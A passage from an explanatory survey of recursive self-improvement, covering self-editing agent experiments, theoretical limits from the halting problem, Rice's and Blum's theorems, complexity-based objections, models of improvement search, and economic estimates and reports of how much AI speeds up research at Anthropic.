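Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced a better improver as well as better reviewers. Part of the gain again came from fixing the answer format, since the initial task agent had the same problem here. The advantage also shrank with time. After 200 rounds, the full system reached 0.640 starting from the transferred agents and 0.610 starting from scratch, but the difference was not significant. The transferred agents' experience may have saved time without leading to a much better result.

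The meta agents also built their own ways to monitor themselves. One wrote a program that recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on which changes had worked and why, and later versions read them before making new edits. In paper review, the system added a check for agents that gave nearly every paper the same verdict. All of this was ordinary Python code that read ordinary files. But it compared one version with another and, unlike Black's counter, couldn't show what happened inside a single run.

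### A stack of improvers or one improver

A designer who wants a better improver could add a second improver to work on it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) mentions one such system, MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a slow loop improves the procedure that guides a faster one. But the top improver stays fixed, and adding another above it only moves the problem up a level. Zhang and colleagues give this endless regress as their reason for using one program that edits itself. Their design resembles Steunebrink's reflective bungalow, where a single interpreter does the job of every level.

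Testing a stack also takes many trial agents. If judging one improver takes 80 agents, judging 80 improvers takes 6,400, and a third level would raise this to 512,000. A hyperagent avoids the extra trials because a single score covers both of its parts. But a higher score doesn't show which part improved, and Zhang and colleagues needed the separate transfer experiment to find out.

A stack of improvers makes some repairs easier. If the lower improver breaks, the one above can replace it, whereas a broken meta agent may be unable to repair itself. Hyperagents rely on an archive of earlier versions to recover from such failures. In the main Hyperagents experiments, the agents couldn't change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents.

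In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. The agents soon replaced it with known methods for balancing promising candidates against little-tried ones. The average score over the two tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

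## How far can repeated self-improvement go?

The hyperagents that graded mathematics scored hardly any higher after 200 rounds than after 50. A loop may level off like this because its model is too weak or its search is too narrow, and a designer can sometimes fix these problems. Other limits apply to every program, whoever designs it.

### What no rewrite can achieve

In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can run any other machine's program from a description of that machine. Ordinary programming languages have the same property, universality, because a programmer can use any of them to write an interpreter for any other. A fixed interpreter can therefore run a program through all its rewrites by always carrying out the current text, so some fixed program can compute whatever a self-rewriting program eventually computes. Extra levels of interpreter add no new computable functions,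 though they may make a program easier to change or let it find a faster method.

A particular program can still gain abilities. One that can only add could rewrite itself into one that computes Fibonacci numbers. But it can't gain an ability that no program has. The standard example is a procedure `(halts? p d)` that always tells correctly whether program p will finish when run on input d. Suppose somebody had one, and wrote this:

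```
(define contrary
  (lambda (p)
    (if (halts? p p)
        (run-forever)
        'done)))
```

When `contrary` is run on its own text, it runs forever if `halts?` predicts that it will finish, and finishes at once if `halts?` predicts that it won't. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists. Code at level 1 can monitor a program at level 0 and stop it after an hour, but no number of rewrites will let it always determine whether the program would have finished eventually.

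In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result. It covers every property of what a program computes, apart from properties that all programs share or none has. For self-improvement, the important property is "gives the same answers as the old version". Suppose a checker could always decide this. Take any program p with no side effects and any input d, and offer the checker this variant of `fib`:

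```
(define new-fib
  (lambda (n)
    (p d)
    (fib n)))
```

The variant, `new-fib`, runs p on d, ignores the result and then computes `fib`. It returns the same values as `fib` if p finishes, and never returns if p runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly approves or rejects every possible rewrite. Proofs about particular rewrites are still possible, such as the proof by induction that the version of `fib` with `step` is right for whole numbers from 0 upwards. A self-improving program also chooses which changes to consider, so it can discard any change it can't prove correct, although it will lose some good ones that way.

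The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, and it concerns their complete behaviour over all inputs. Anyone can still find out whether a program solves a given puzzle within ten seconds by running it for that long. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Yampolskiy overstates the theorem when he takes it to mean that nobody can test an arbitrarily chosen program for a property such as being very intelligent.

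A program that keeps making itself faster won't necessarily become the fastest program for its task, because some tasks have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967. For example, there is a task where, for any program that takes T(n) steps on input n, another program takes at most log₂ T(n) steps on all inputs beyond some point. If the slower program takes a million steps on one of those inputs, the faster one takes at most 20. There is then a third program that is faster than the second by the same rule, and so on without end.

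This result has limited relevance to practical self-improvement, because Blum constructed these tasks for the proof and nobody needs them done. The speed-up may also begin only at inputs too large for any real computer. Blum later proved that, for large enough speed-ups, no general procedure can turn each version into a faster one, so a self-improving program has no reliable way to find the next version, even though one always exists.

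Many practical tasks do have a minimum running time. Storing past results cut the number of calls for fib(20) by a factor of 561, but switching to the version with `step` then cut it by less than a factor of two. Any program that computes fib(n) has to write out about 0.69n binary digits, so speedups by factors of 561 can't continue indefinitely. Some skills also have a limit on how well they can be performed. Yampolskiy's example is checkers, which researchers have solved, so no program can play it better than the existing solution.

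### Can a closed program add information to itself?

Matt Mahoney (2008) raised a different objection in *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted to the internet mailing list SL4. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps to produce the next. Mahoney asked for a working model of agents that become more intelligent without outside tests or advice. His reasons for doubt included the claim that a machine can't output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.

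The algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x) of a piece of data x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million a's has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses nearly always have a complexity of about a million bits, because listing them is usually the shortest way to specify them.

The claim is false as stated. Peter de Blanc gave a counterexample on the list, in which a machine copies itself and adds 1 to a model number in the copy. Its descendants are all different, so there are infinitely many of them, but only finitely many machines are no more complex than the first. Some descendant must therefore be more complex than the first machine, and the parent of the earliest such descendant has produced a machine more complex than itself.

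The increase is tiny, though. McCabe (2008) replied to de Blanc with the general rule that the complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant. A bound on self-improvement follows:

1. Let P₁ be a program that writes P₂, which writes P₃, and so on, with no input from outside and no random choices.
2. To print Pₙ, it is enough to have the text of P₁, the number n, and a short fixed loop that runs each program to get the next.
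3. The text of P₁ can be compressed to K(P₁) bits, and the number n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where it ends.

The result, for large n, is

`K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c`

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. After a million generations, the terms that depend on n come to about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. After a trillion generations they come to about 51. Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved a bound of this order, and concludes that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

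The bound is correct, but the conclusion follows only if a more able program must also be more complex. McCabe objected that a billion PCs can do vastly more than one PC, yet are not much more complex. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied at greater length in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008). He imagined a closed program that runs a contest among 10⁴⁴ simulated organisms and prints the winner. The winner might be very intricate, but its complexity would exceed the program's by at most a small constant. A few million random changes to the organism would then greatly increase its complexity and probably kill it.

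Yudkowsky accepted one real connection between complexity and ability. A program that correctly decides halting for all programs up to N bits long must itself have a complexity of roughly N bits. It doesn't follow that adding complexity lets a program decide more cases, since random bits would add just as much complexity.

Yudkowsky also doubted that outside data would help much with mathematics. If a light in the sky flashed the right answers to halting problems, a program that couldn't already solve those problems would have no grounds to trust the light. He did accept that a closed program has limits. For example, he thought it shouldn't be able to find the longest time a halting 100-state Turing machine can run.

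Complexity also ignores running time, which is most of what people want to improve. A program that learns chess by playing against itself has almost the same complexity after a billion practice games as after one, because anyone could recreate the later version from the original code and the number of games. But only the later version can play well without more practice. Similarly, a stored table of fib(0) to fib(1,000) adds hardly any complexity to a program that contains `fib`, but it saves an enormous amount of computation.

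Yampolskiy gives another argument that overlooks time. Suppose a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. He reasons that the rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all, which is a contradiction. But he treats being unable to solve the problem now as being unable ever to produce something that can. Mahoney similarly argued that an agent able to test a more intelligent one would already be as intelligent. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who can't see how to factorise 8,051 can quickly confirm that it equals 83 × 97.

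The information argument still holds for facts that no computation can supply. A program can't discover the result of a coin toss by rewriting itself, and neither can any successor it builds without looking at the coin. The same is true of how a new drug affects patients, or which requests users will send tomorrow. A program needs observations to learn these facts, and the bound no longer applies once it has them. For example, the bound doesn't apply to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which gets information from its tests and from the huge amount of text behind its language models.

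Mahoney wanted to exclude systems that use information that wasn't there at the start, so he didn't count machine learning, human education or evolution as recursive self-improvement. But his stricter definition captured very little. Denis (2008), another member of the list, argued that a program that rewrites itself isn't essentially different from one that changes its data, and that the only gain is a constant amount of storage. Mahoney agreed that, under his definitions, a self-improving program was the same as a simple program whose output improves with more time.

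### Why earlier programs ran out of steam

None of these theorems predicts how soon a real program will stall. John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) looked for an explanation in past attempts. Since 1956, researchers had tried to build programs that could keep improving themselves, and every attempt had stopped at a disappointingly low level. Some of these researchers had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall thought that EURISKO and Lenat's earlier program AM had come closest, but that they had also stopped improving.

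His main explanation is that search gets harder as a program grows. Each time the program finds and builds a useful addition, it has a larger structure to search for the next one. Suppose each line of a program has 50 possible edits. A program of 100 lines has 5,000 single edits and about 12 million pairs of edits. A program of 1,000 lines has 50,000 single edits and about 1.2 billion pairs. If the next improvement needs two edits that work only together, a tenfold growth in the program makes it about a hundred times harder to find by blind search. Hall saw the same limit in genetic programming, which evolves programs through random changes and selection.

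His other explanation is inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of answer over others. Every learner needs one, because the evidence always fits many possible answers. A program that looks for improvements only by storing past results will quickly find a way to speed up `fib`, but it will never write the version with `step`. If it considers every possible program, it will be too slow to find either. On this argument, any learner fast enough to be useful can find only some kinds of answer.

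Hall then gave reasons to think that the stalling isn't inevitable. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so if stalling were inevitable, it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and programmers might find out what it is and copy it. His strongest example is science. Individual scientists get stuck in their habits and eventually die, but the community contains people with many different biases, some of whom will suit the next problem. Hall could see no upper bound on what the community could learn in the long run. If people could build one machine with human-level intelligence, they could build a community of them.

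Science is a less decisive example than Hall suggests, because the number of scientists and the money spent on them have also grown. Science might keep advancing only because people keep putting more into it, rather than because each advance leads to more.

Hall also expected any takeoff to be gradual. He thought a single machine of average human ability wouldn't be enough, and that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was among the least developed parts of the field. Programming is now one of the things language models do best. These models also weaken his argument from search, because they don't have to try pairs of edits at random, but they have their own biases, learned from code written by people.

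### A search that takes logarithmic time

*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wenyi Wang, 2018) shows what self-improvement could achieve if the search went well. Its model has a finite set of programs, each of which writes other programs with fixed probabilities, and one program is the target. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the target. At each step, the current program writes another, which replaces it if the new program's score is lower.

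His small example has four programs, here called A to D, with A as the target:

| Program | Chance of writing A, B, C, D | Expected steps to reach A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0 |
| B | 75%, 0%, 25%, 0% | 1.33 |
| C | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.67 |
| D | 0%, 58%, 0%, 42% | 3.06 |

D can never write the target directly, but its score is close to C's because it often writes B, and B usually writes A. The score therefore measures how well a program leads to good programs, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its descendants.

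Wang then simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, a little over a million. The starting program could write any of them with equal probability, while each of the others could write only between 10 and 100, chosen at random. The expected number of steps grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs on one of the largest sets found the target. Picking programs at random until finding the target would have taken about a million tries on average.

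The assumptions explain much of this success. If each program can write about 55 others at random, a chain of about four programs typically leads from any program in a set of a million to any other, since 55⁴ is about nine million. Each link may take dozens of tries, but the number of links grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. The score then shows which programs lie on a short route.

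Real programs don't come with such scores. Wang computed his in advance with a method that has to process every program in the set, and he acknowledged that this takes longer than checking each one to find the best. When that work is included, the self-improving search is slower than the plain one. His programs also have no memory of earlier attempts, and their links are random, whereas real programs mostly write programs that resemble themselves. A designer would need a score that takes little computation and still guides the search toward better programs. Wang suggested scoring programs on tasks, as the systems that test their variants do, but he left open what happens when the score is noisy or biased.

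### What would count as compounding

Progress can speed up without any program getting better at making improvements. Suppose three successive improvements would take one worker 100, 120 and 144 days, so each is harder than the last. If the number of workers doubles each time, from one to two to four, the improvements take 100, 60 and 36 days.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates the two by defining "recursive gain". A system has positive recursive gain when it helps build a new version that needs less work to make the next improvement of similar size, or that makes a bigger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next. In the example, the work per improvement goes up, so the gain is negative even though the pace nearly triples. This pattern is common outside AI. The paper cites research by Nicholas Bloom and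 others, who found that research effort had risen in a range of industries while its productivity had fallen.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, checked how often researchers gather the evidence needed. They read 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. In 60 per cent, the researchers tested the result on tasks they hadn't used to select changes, but they tested the results of at least two reruns of the whole loop in only 22 per cent.

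The best evidence for a better improver is what Chen and colleagues call a swap test. Researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting program and budget, then compare what each produces. Of 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers on these equal terms. To show compounding, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the improvers' gains kept growing, counting all the resources used. Even an accelerating rise in benchmark scores isn't enough to show this.

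### How strong the loop has to be

The largest self-improvement loop today is in AI companies, where researchers use language models to build the next models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong this loop would have to be to accelerate without more researchers or computing power.

They start from algorithmic efficiency, written A. If A triples, developers need only a third as much computing to train a model of the same ability. The other quantities are capability, C, and research effort, R. An elasticity ε is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

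`return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1`

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. It accounts for the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. The other two factors measure how much a more capable model adds to research effort, and how much capability rises when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. From past models they estimate the last factor at about 6.5. They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The middle factor must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

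There are almost no direct measurements of how much each extra point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic later reported in a survey that a newer Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. On these figures, an initial 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to further gains of roughly 6, 3 and then 2 per cent, and the process fades out. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

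The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they consider it very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. The other inputs are just as uncertain, though, and some of that uncertainty points the other way. They list several published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. The following table repeats their calculation with different estimates and leaves the rest unchanged:

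| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough to cross the threshold. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for settling whether it has been crossed.

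### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

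By August, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its own model produced the ratings. The figures also don't measure how much work the next improvement takes, so a company could hand a quarter of its research to a model and still find each advance harder than the last.

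METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published more direct evidence on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the report. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. People remained in control of the research and used the models mainly as assistants.

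Employees with access to the most capable internal model also estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation, doubling productivity would cross the threshold if the new model were less than about 4.5 ECI points better than the old one. But the productivity estimates come from informal polls and interviews, and people can misjudge how long a job would have taken without help. A company's research output also rises by a smaller factor than its employees' productivity, because research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour.

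The finding of 1.9 times is better supported, but METR relied on Anthropic's internal data and its own version of the ECI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that METR had complete independence in drawing its conclusions. He also said that Anthropic had redacted much of the report, and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

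A pace 1.9 times as fast is a real acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the loop can keep accelerating. Showing that it can would require the pace to keep rising while the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed, and neither has stayed fixed at the leading companies.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a loop could pass the threshold for a while and then slow down. Suppose training a model has two stages of 50 hours each and AI can speed up only one of them. Making that stage a hundred times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 50.5. Making it another hundred times faster saves only about half an hour more. They call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A growth spurt is more likely when AI helps mainly with work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

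Other shortages could have the same effect, such as too little computing power for experiments or good data. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic so far. But a stage that takes half the total time today won't look like a significant bottleneck until the rest of the work takes almost no time.
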